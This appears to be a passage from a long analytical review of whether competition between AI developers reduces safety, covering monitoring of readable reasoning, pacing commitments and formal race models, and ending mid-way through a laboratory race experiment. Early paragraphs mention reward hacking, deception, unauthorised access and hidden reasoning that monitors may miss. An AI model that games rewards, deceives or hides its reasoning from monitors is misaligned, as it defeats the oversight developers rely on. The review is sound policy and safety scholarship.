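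A developer gives up less by monitoring a model's readable reasoning than by committing to keep it readable. That commitment would be tested if a model with hidden reasoning turned out to be clearly more capable and the developer had to decide whether to give it up. Competition would strongly influence the decision, since any competitor could adopt hidden reasoning and get the same gain. Doubt about the measure would also matter, because the written reasoning may not reflect everything that drives a model's behaviour. OpenAI's detectors of internal activity are partly a safeguard against that possibility.

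### Giving up training methods that work

Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of a method that is profitable and poorly understood. It teaches models to finish long tasks, but it also teaches reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developers intended. OpenAI expects reward hacking, deception and unauthorised access to become more dangerous as models improve. It is keeping the method but adding safeguards, such as reward systems that better detect unsafe behaviour and training that makes models more honest about what they did. In August it had its largest planned run on hold but had not cancelled it. A developer without competitors would also find reinforcement learning hard to abandon, because it produces much of what customers pay for.

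Developers also use their newest models to help build the next ones. Amodei warned in September that this loop could advance AI systems faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and wrote that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Two months later Anthropic announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve the capabilities of future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of frontier companies.

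That difference is some of the better evidence that rivalry limits safety measures. Anthropic could wait longer without new technology, but on its own it will wait only a sixth to a quarter as long as it recommends for all developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability growth, requires collective action among developers and government measures "that shift incentives". But both companies have an interest in blaming competition for what they have not done, and a monopolist would also have a reason not to wait longer, since waiting would delay its next product.

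Even the 14-day wait may cost Anthropic little. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not expect much harm to the business. The statistician Olle Häggström (2026) thought the offer far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's model, Claude, would follow once self-improvement took off, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

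The table names only developers whose practice is public, so a missing name does not prove that a company skips the measure.

| Measure | Main cost | Who does it, late 2026 | Likely reason for omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer testing and safety cases | Weeks or months before each use or release | OpenAI reviews models between stages and is still developing safety cases | Rivalry and lost revenue; for full safety cases, missing knowledge |
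| Embedded evaluators | Staff time; exposure of secrets and failures | Anthropic | Fear of exposure, only partly because of rivals |
| Security against theft by a state | Engineering work and slower research | No confirmed adopter; OpenAI has strengthened its research systems | Missing technology, then rivalry; some developers publish their weights |
| Training without live internet access | Rebuilt systems and delayed research | OpenAI; Anthropic restricts access in internal evaluations | Underestimated danger |
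| Readable reasoning | About 20% of the inference compute monitored, plus any gain from hidden reasoning | OpenAI tests for it and monitors it | Scarce chips and doubt; rivalry if hidden reasoning works better |
| Giving up risky training methods | Slower growth in capability | Anthropic, for 14 days after each frontier model; no known adopter for reinforcement learning | Rivalry and revenue |

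## Race models in which safety is chosen once

In a formal model, a researcher can remove a developer's rivals, leave everything else unchanged, and work out how much safety the remaining developer would choose, which nobody can do with real companies. In the simplest models, each developer chooses its level of safety once and the race then ends. In other models, such as those in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), developers choose how fast or how far to go.

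### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The race has five rules.

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
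2. Each team picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely.

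The letter *e* stands for enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity is also the contest prize, the part of the reward that goes only to the team that finishes first, so it could simply be the profit a company misses by coming second and need not involve hatred.

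Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Its payoff from winning is therefore just under *s* − Δ, while its payoff from losing is (1 − *e*)*s*. It gains by overtaking the leader if

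*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt the other team to overtake it. That level is Δ/*e*, capped at 1. The same formula applies with more than two teams if Δ is the gap between the best team and the second best.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win by dropping its safety just below 0.2, but its payoff would then be just under 0.2, and it gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for a payoff of just under 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

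Both teams would be better off if both chose full safety. The leader would still win, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could then break the agreement, win with a safety level just under 0.8, and get a payoff of almost 0.8. The argument from competition is at least coherent, because two rational teams can end up with a risk that neither wants. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) can test whether players actually behave this way.

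### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when teams know only their own capability, and when they do not know even that. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1, so the largest possible capability advantage is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
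|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In every row, risk is higher with five teams than with two, and higher with high enmity than with low. Risk is lowest when teams do not know where they stand in the race, because they cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would decide it. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader knows that another team is close behind.

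Risk also depends on how much a team can gain by cutting corners. If μ is 4 instead of 1, differences in capability are usually too large for a reckless team to make up. With two teams, public capabilities and an enmity of 0.5, raising μ from 1 to 4 reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to 12%.

Adding teams does not always make the race more dangerous. If μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

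### A long enough lead does the work of a monopoly

Armstrong and colleagues analyse only races, but the payoffs in their model also determine what a lone developer would do. It wins whatever its score, so its payoff is *s*. It therefore chooses *s* = 1, which reduces the risk of disaster to zero.

A developer with rivals makes the same choice if its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams. If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough, because the follower could overtake a fully safe leader only by accepting at least a 50% chance of disaster, and it would rather lose than take that risk. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can choose full safety at any level of enmity, because even a follower that takes no precautions cannot catch up.

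If full safety delayed a project by ten months, a lead of 0.5 would be five months. A leader can sometimes accept a delay longer than its lead without losing the race, if its nearest rival fears a disaster and knows how large a risk it would have to take to win.

Such leads are uncommon in the model. With μ = 1 and enmity 0.5, the best team is far enough ahead in 25% of two-team races and in only 3% of five-team races. Those percentages assume that every capability is equally likely, and real companies differ in money, chips and staff in ways that could produce longer leads. A lead also helps only if the leader knows about it, because a company that is a year ahead but thinks its rival is a month behind will behave as if the race were close.

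Lower enmity has the same effect as a longer lead. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model: every team promises to donate part of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. Suppose that the teams in the earlier example pledge 60% and value a donated dollar half as much as one they keep. Losing is then less bad relative to winning, so the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.29 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Both teams gain even after the donation: the leader's payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.49 and the follower's from 0.20 to 0.35. These gains don't require a change in the number of competitors, but they do depend on the winner keeping its promise.

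### Why the lone developer is so safe

The lone developer's perfect record follows largely from the model's assumptions. The only drawback of safety in the model is that it lowers a team's score. It requires no money, delays no income, and leaves the finished system just as useful. Without rivals, a lower score doesn't matter, so any developer that dislikes disasters will choose as much safety as possible. The model therefore shows how rivalry can reduce safety, but it is weak evidence that a real monopolist would accept the alignment tax, because the model includes no such tax for a monopolist.

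A lone developer may not choose full safety if precautions also make the finished system less valuable. Let *k* be the fraction of the system's value lost at full safety. The developer's payoff at safety level *s* is then *s*(1 − *ks*), which is highest at *s* = 1/(2*k*), or at *s* = 1 if 1/(2*k*) is greater than 1. If full safety reduces the system's value by 30%, the developer still chooses it. If full safety reduces the value by 80%, the developer chooses a safety level of 0.625 and accepts a 37.5% chance of disaster, even without a rival.

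In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where more advanced technology earns more, a monopolist likewise keeps advancing until the added risk outweighs the added profit.

The model also leaves out harm to third parties, which gives even a monopolist a reason to underspend on safety. In the model, a disaster reduces every team's payoff to zero but harms nobody outside the race.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

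*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives safety a more realistic drawback. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. Each divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending more on safety makes a catastrophe, or "doom", less likely but delays AGI. Even a firm without competitors would therefore have some reason to limit its spending on safety if it wanted AGI soon.

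To isolate the effect of competition, the economists keep the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. Each firm then puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in doom. A firm that speeds up takes some of the prize from its rivals and neglects the part of the extra risk that they bear, which is called a hazard externality. Merging the firms removes this externality within the industry, because a single owner has no rivals to take the prize from or put the risk on.

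In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, each firm races even though it expects to lose on average from the arrival of AGI. With fewer firms, each can expect to gain. In an example with invented numbers, the prize is worth 100 and every firm loses 100 if doom occurs. With two firms and a 5% chance of doom, AGI is worth 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5 to each firm on average. With six firms and a 20% chance of doom, it is worth 0.8 × 16.7 − 0.2 × 100, or about −6.7. A firm that dropped out would do worse, with an expected payoff near −20, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still face almost the same risk of doom.

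The economists' public policy school, in its account of the research, suggests that this helps explain why some AI leaders warn about catastrophe and call for regulation while investing billions in the race (UChicago Harris, 2026). Such behaviour need not be hypocritical, because above the critical number a firm would welcome a rule that slowed everyone down but would still lose by slowing down alone.

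Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources make doom less likely, because firms expect to benefit from AGI and so have reason to spend part of the extra resources on making it turn out well. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, says that limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them leaves room to pursue both safety and new capability. Above the critical number, extra resources make doom more likely, probably because AGI is a bad prospect for everyone except the winner, so each firm uses the resources to improve its chance of winning.

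A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in an industry with many companies but increase it in one with few. So a government that merged several companies into one and then severely limited the merged company's access to chips could undo some of the merger's benefit.

In the model, a race can also become safer without shrinking to one firm. If one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less to fear from being overtaken. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private companies.

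It is less clear whether five competitors are worse than two. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reaches the opposite result: two competitors can be the most dangerous number. In its model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but the player with the loosest restrictions determines everyone's risk of catastrophe. When all *N* players are equally strong, the advantage from loosening slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The advantage shrinks because a slight loosening is less likely to change the winner in a larger field. If players value victory much less than survival, adding competitors makes them more careful.

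In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers always shifts resources toward speed. In both models, moving from one developer to two increases the danger, but the models give different results for a merger that turns five developers into two. Polborn's lone developer is also safe for much the same reason as Armstrong and colleagues' is. The only drawback of tighter restrictions is a weaker position in the contest, and a lone developer has no rival.

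### When to help the leader

A government could give one developer a safe lead by subsidizing its computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the effects of such subsidies. In its model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the developers' total performance, and a disaster hurts every developer. Safety costs money in this model, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

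The results depend on how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. Jensen and colleagues measure this with a number θ: if performance rises by 1%, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by θ%, unless the developer spends more on safety. Suppose a developer must quadruple the compute it uses for performance or safety to double either one. Doubling its spending on both then multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by about 1.19 if θ is 0.5, and by about 0.71 if θ is 2. The turning point is θ = 1, above which cheaper compute for everyone makes disaster more likely.

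A subsidy for one developer works best when it is so large that the others can no longer compete in practice. The favoured developer can then turn its attention from performance to safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. Such a subsidy creates the long lead described by Armstrong and colleagues. A smaller subsidy can do harm, because it speeds up the developer that gets it without ending the race.

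Jensen and colleagues compare giving a moderate subsidy to a developer that is better at turning compute into performance with giving it to the weaker rival. If capable systems are much harder to make safe, helping the stronger developer is usually better, because widening the gap reduces the competitive pressure on the likely winner, while narrowing it would encourage both to cut corners on safety. If safety gets only slightly harder and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better, because a wider gap would push the weaker developer to neglect safety. In one example, where the stronger developer is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price of compute, the safest choice at the highest values of θ is to subsidise neither.

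Jensen and colleagues found that subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often reduces safety, because the rival responds by taking more risks. The subsidy helps more reliably when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. They tested these claims on a computer for many combinations of assumptions but did not prove them in general.

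The result about very large subsidies also assumes that performance has value only as a means of winning. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result no longer strictly holds if developers also want advanced AI sooner for its own sake. Real developers do, because even a monopolist loses income by delaying.

### What customers and courts add

None of these models includes customers who refuse to buy an unsafe product. In most industries, customers are one of the main reasons companies spend money on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who were then working at OpenAI, described three pressures on companies to make their products safe: customers pay less for products they think are dangerous, courts make companies compensate people they injure, and regulators set minimum standards. Drug companies, like AI developers,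 gain a great deal by reaching the market early, yet they do not race to abandon safety testing. Askell and her coauthors thought the most plausible reason was that these pressures stop standards from falling too far.

All three pressures are weaker for AI. A customer can't inspect a large model for hidden faults, and even its developer may not know how it will fail. Third parties suffer much of the harm, and regulators lack the knowledge to write good rules. If AI advances in sudden leaps, a company might gain an enormous advantage before the market or a court could react.

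In this account, a company certain to be first would invest in safety only as much as customers, courts and regulators made worthwhile, plus whatever its staff did out of conscience. That could be less than full safety, and competition would reduce it further. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they note that in many industries later entrants do better because they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes. Where that is true, speed is worth less and competitors have less reason to skimp on safety.

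They also distinguish between being ahead of competitors and having none. A company that expected to stay the only supplier would probably face weaker market pressure for safety, because dissatisfied customers would have nowhere else to go, though some pressure would remain. In their analysis, the best position for safety is a secure lead with competitors still in the market, because the leader does not have to hurry but can still lose customers by being careless.

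Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how competition can increase safety spending. One company supplies a language model to several firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot makes a mistake, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays for it. An agency that trains its chatbot to make fewer mistakes lowers its own costs and takes business from the others, so competing agencies spend more on this training than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit. By Tsoy's formulas, competition makes each chatbot's safety training about 1.5 times as extensive if five agencies sell moderately similar services, doubling the training data halves the mistakes, and the agencies do some of the safety training themselves.

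More competition can also reduce the total, because it lowers the agencies' profits and therefore the return on each improvement. The supplier has no competitors in the main version of the model, but it too may invest less than would be best for the industry, because its investment in safety benefits every agency and it can recover only part of that benefit through its fees.

Tsoy considers ordinary mistakes but not catastrophes, for which market pressure is least reliable. Customers cannot learn from an accident that happens only once, and a court cannot make a company pay more than it has.

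## Race models in which developers choose how fast to go

A developer that builds powerful systems before researchers have learned how to control them can increase the danger even if it drops no precautions. Several models from 2026 therefore let developers choose their speed. In these models, safety improves with time, so the danger depends on how long a developer is willing to wait.

### What a month of delay is worth

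In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. Compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do, and research speed grows with the square root of the compute it receives. If developers put half their compute into research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving that share adds only about four months, because a slower developer reaches the later stages with more compute.

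A developer faces danger every month it runs a system, and again each time it trains a more capable one. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts all later danger by 64%. A developer that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the dangers of that level.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole takeoff period to get a cumulative hazard *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 means a 75% chance. The value of a month, *V*, is how much one more month of delay lowers *H*. At full speed, the extra knowledge lowers *H* by about 0.11 and the longer exposure raises it by about 0.03. The net reduction is 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3% a month. A one-month delay would therefore cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

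*V* shrinks as a developer slows down, because less danger remains to remove. The developer keeps slowing until *V* equals what it would lose by delaying another month, which Gan calls the hurdle. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as illustrative inputs.

### Why a racing developer refuses to wait

Suppose three developers are tied in a race. Each has a business worth 1 that it keeps even if it loses, and the winner also gets a prize worth 3. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so without a catastrophe its expected payoff is 2. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three businesses and the prize.

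One developer considers arriving a month later:

1. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the delay costs it 0.25% of its value.
2. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Falling a month behind lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it 0.05 of its expected value of 2, or 2.5%.
3. Its own work causes only a third of the industry's danger, so the delay reduces *H* by only *V*/3.

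The developer accepts the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that *V* must be at least 8.25%. In general,

hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds (0.075 here), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (0.5 here). Of the 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%, discounting supplies 0.25 points, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest prize the remaining 7.5.

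If the three developers all adopted the same research share, nobody's chance of winning would change and each month of delay would bring its full benefit. The hurdle would fall to 0.25%. The developers would cut capability research to 0.06% of compute and lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

The share of that gap that the contest explains depends on which of the two forces Gan removes first. If speed no longer affects who wins but each developer still ignores the risk to the others, the takeoff period lasts 55 months and the probability is 12%. Removing the contest first thus closes 91% of the gap. If developers instead count all the danger they cause but still compete for the prize, the probability is 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The two shares average 65%. The forces reinforce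 each other, because a developer that counts a third of the danger needs three times as large a benefit before it gives up any of its chance at the prize.

Gan chose κ so that three developers would put half their compute into research. The 18-month race is therefore an assumption of the model, and this assumption accounts for part of the contest's large role. Discounting at 3% a year cannot explain such speed, so the prize must explain it.

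The gap narrows if AI is less dangerous. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a month of delay is worth 1.7%, about seven times the coordinated hurdle instead of 33 times. Coordination lowers the probability to 3.8% and, by Gan's formula for arrival dates, lengthens the takeoff period to about 48 months. The contest then explains 44% of the gap on average.

### From three developers to one

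Gan states the hurdle for two or more developers, so setting *N* to 1 is an extrapolation, though a simple one. The contest term disappears because *N* − 1 is zero, and *Nr* becomes *r*. A lone developer therefore makes the same choice as three developers that coordinate.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Compute in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
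| 1 (extrapolated) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

Going from three developers to two lowers the probability by 22 percentage points, and going from two to one lowers it by another 47. On these numbers, a merger that leaves one serious rival achieves less than a third of the reduction that a monopoly would.

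A national project with a foreign rival a year behind would also fall well short. If coordinating developers can delay by at most 12 months, the best they can achieve is a 30-month takeoff with a 47% probability of catastrophe.

The table assumes that three developers together are as dangerous as one working at the same research share. Gan also tries a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, so a lone developer creates a third as much as three do. By that version's formula, the lone developer would face less danger and finish sooner, after about 55 months, with about a 4% probability of catastrophe. In Gan's calculations for one to five developers, total risk rises with each additional developer.

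A lone developer slows down only if it expects delay to greatly reduce the danger. The value of a month at a given research share is proportional to *H*. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were about 4%, a month would be worth 0.25%, and a lone developer would have no reason to put less than half its compute into research. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophic risk are 5% to 10%. At 5%, a month is worth 0.31%, barely enough to make a patient lone developer slow down.

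Open source could have the same effect as a monopoly without removing any competitors. If each developer immediately published everything it learned about building more capable AI, all of them would advance together, and none could win the prize by being faster. With three developers, extra research by one would move the shared frontier only a third as far as it would move a frontier of its own. The gain from earlier arrival and the added danger would shrink in the same proportion, and the hurdle would fall to *r*. Gan presents this as an ideal case. Real developers publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

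### When rivals restrain themselves

In Gan's model, each developer picks one speed and keeps to it, so none can respond when another slows down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

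The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can pace, meaning they advance together exactly as fast as the threshold rises. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by a smaller amount, β. In the simplest case, the danger above the threshold is a constant rate λ, and there are three possibilities.

- **Low risk, λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β).** Pacing cannot last. Even with the danger included, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together.
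- **Intermediate risk.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- **High risk, λ above (1 − *g*)α.** Pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not. A firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth 0.34. But if each firm expects the other to race regardless, both race, because a firm that slowed down would lose its position without any lasting gain in safety.

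The firms can escape this without merging if one firm's restraint leads the other to hold back too. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader waits at the threshold while the follower catches up, and then both stay there. The firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race from then on if either breaks away. A firm that breaks away gains a lead but gives up a safe and profitable future. Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries because a firm then gives up less growth by pacing.

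This restraint requires the firms to see each other's progress. If *g* is 0.5 and a firm can hide its newest models for six months, it can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. At intermediate risk, the firms therefore keep pacing themselves only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, like those Anthropic has let in, could shorten it.

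Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, directly compares rivals with a monopolist. When two firms observe each other perfectly, they never stop before a monopolist would, but they do eventually stop. If a rival's progress leaves the percentage gain from a firm's own progress unchanged, the firms stop exactly where the monopolist would. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

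A single owner of both firms could choose pacing at intermediate risk without having to rely on trust. At low risk, the owner might still have both firms race, because that brings the highest total profit if the owner discounts the future enough.

A developer with no rival might be less cautious than two rivals that pace. In the numerical example, a rival's advance cancels half of what a firm gains from its own advance, while a lone developer keeps the whole gain. If the profit formula is extended to a single firm by holding the other's capability fixed, racing is worth 0.53 and pacing 0.50, so the firm would race where two rivals could have paced. Fudenberg and Koh do not make this calculation in the September paper. It assumes that a monopolist profits from each improvement as much as a competing firm would, but a monopolist that already has every customer may gain less.

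### What a lone developer would still get wrong

In Gan's model, a lone developer loses only 3% a year by delaying, and income from customers during the takeoff period is left out. Impatient investors and lost revenue would both increase the loss from each month of delay, as a higher discount rate would. The other hurdles in Gan's paper therefore give a rough idea of how a less patient lone developer would behave, if the extrapolation to one developer holds.

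| Cost of a month's delay | Rate per year | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 3% | 69 months | 6% |
| 0.75% | 9% | 55 months | 12% |
| 2.75% | 33% | 37 months | 33% |
| 8.3% | about 100% | 18 months | 75% |

Ordinary commercial impatience could double the risk, but a lone developer would have to lose about 8% of its value with every month of delay for impatience to have the same effect as a race. Going slower may also lose less revenue than it seems, because compute no longer used for research can serve customers. At the slowest pace in the table, customers could have 95% of compute instead of 45%, although they would be using older models.

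The developers in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's ignore harm to outsiders. This may affect their choice of speed less than one would expect, because a catastrophe would destroy everything the developer has, which gives even a selfish developer a strong reason to avoid it. If a catastrophe also destroyed things worth nine times the developer's stake, and delay did not reduce their value, the right hurdle would fall from 0.25% a month to 0.025%. But a lone developer at the 0.25% hurdle has already removed most of the danger, and waiting another year would lower the probability of catastrophe by less than three percentage points. This reasoning applies only to disasters that would ruin the developer, not to those that mainly harm third parties.

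*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a single firm that does not fully count the harm it causes. Suppose a technology will either benefit society by 100 or harm it by 100, and the firm receives the whole benefit but counts only half the harm. The firm will go ahead if success is at least about 33% likely, even though society should require at least 50%.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm and a regulator learn about a technology's danger both by expanding it and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is a speed limit that changes as evidence arrives. The limit restrains a firm that is too eager but leaves it free to go more slowly, since the firm may know something the regulator does not. The firm in the model has no rivals, so the case for the limit does not depend on competition.

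Society also loses by waiting. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be acceptable if AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer is about 35% if the benefit of extra consumption diminishes slowly as people get richer, 4.9% if it diminishes faster, and 1.9% if it diminishes faster still. If AI also halved death rates, the last two figures would rise to 29% and 26.5%, because longer lives directly offset the risk of losing lives.

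The 75% risk of catastrophe in Gan's race is far above all of these limits. The 6% risk with a patient lone developer is too high for a cautious society that expects AI to bring only higher consumption, but well within the limits of one that expects AI to double life expectancy. The comparison is loose because Gan's catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, which need not mean extinction.

### Speed is not the same as spending

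In Gan's model, a lone developer ends up safer because it spends 5% of its compute on safety for 69 months instead of 18, without raising that share. If it could choose the share, it would move all the compute that serves customers into safety, because customers add nothing to its payoff. No real company would do that. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at the same rate however much the firms spend. Both models therefore predict how fast a lone developer would go, but not how much it would spend on safety.

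A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), does let the safety share vary. In its model, a regulator divides one developer's compute between customers, capability research and safety. The developer has no goals of its own, so the result shows what a regulator should require, not what a monopolist would choose. In the main case, the regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. If capability research keeps half the compute, this frees enough compute for a constant safety share of about 15%, three times the original. Doing more of the safety work early, when it can protect against more of the later danger, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

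The 69-month takeoff period achieves far more with a safety share of only 5%. In Gan's scenario, extra time helps more than a larger safety share. This result depends on an assumed safety yield, which Gan fitted to a judgement that a 12-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) provides the best benchmark for spending itself. Its calculation starts with the value US agencies typically place on a life, $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. How much society should spend also depends on how much risk the money removes.

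Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could eliminate up to half of this risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

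The inputs are highly uncertain, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Stanford's business school that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

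A lone developer would calculate very differently. Suppose it is worth $1 trillion and faces a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would destroy it. Its expected loss is $10 billion, so it would pay no more than that to eliminate the risk. If it also valued the lives of 10,000 employees at $10 million each, the limit would rise to $11 billion. By Jones's method, eliminating the same risk is worth about $34 trillion to the 340 million people of the United States.

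So a lone developer could choose nearly the right speed and still spend far too little on safety. It chooses its speed by weighing one percentage of its own value against another, so the size of the company cancels out. But when it sets a safety budget, it weighs dollars against only the part of the loss that it would bear itself. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, which would address this shortfall whether or not the developer had competitors.

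## Laboratory games about racing and safety

Race models assume that every developer works out its best move and makes it. People often do neither, so researchers have started to study how volunteers, language models and role-playing groups behave in simplified races.

### A race played for money

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the researchers Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. The 340 who finished earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their results. The researchers matched them in pairs and asked each person to act for a company racing for technological supremacy, under these rules:

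1. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
2. The players share 4 points per round in proportion to their speed, and anyone who chose Safe pays 1 point for it. Two Safe players therefore earn 1 each and two Unsafe players 2 each. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on it has a 20% chance of ending after each additional round, which makes the average nine.
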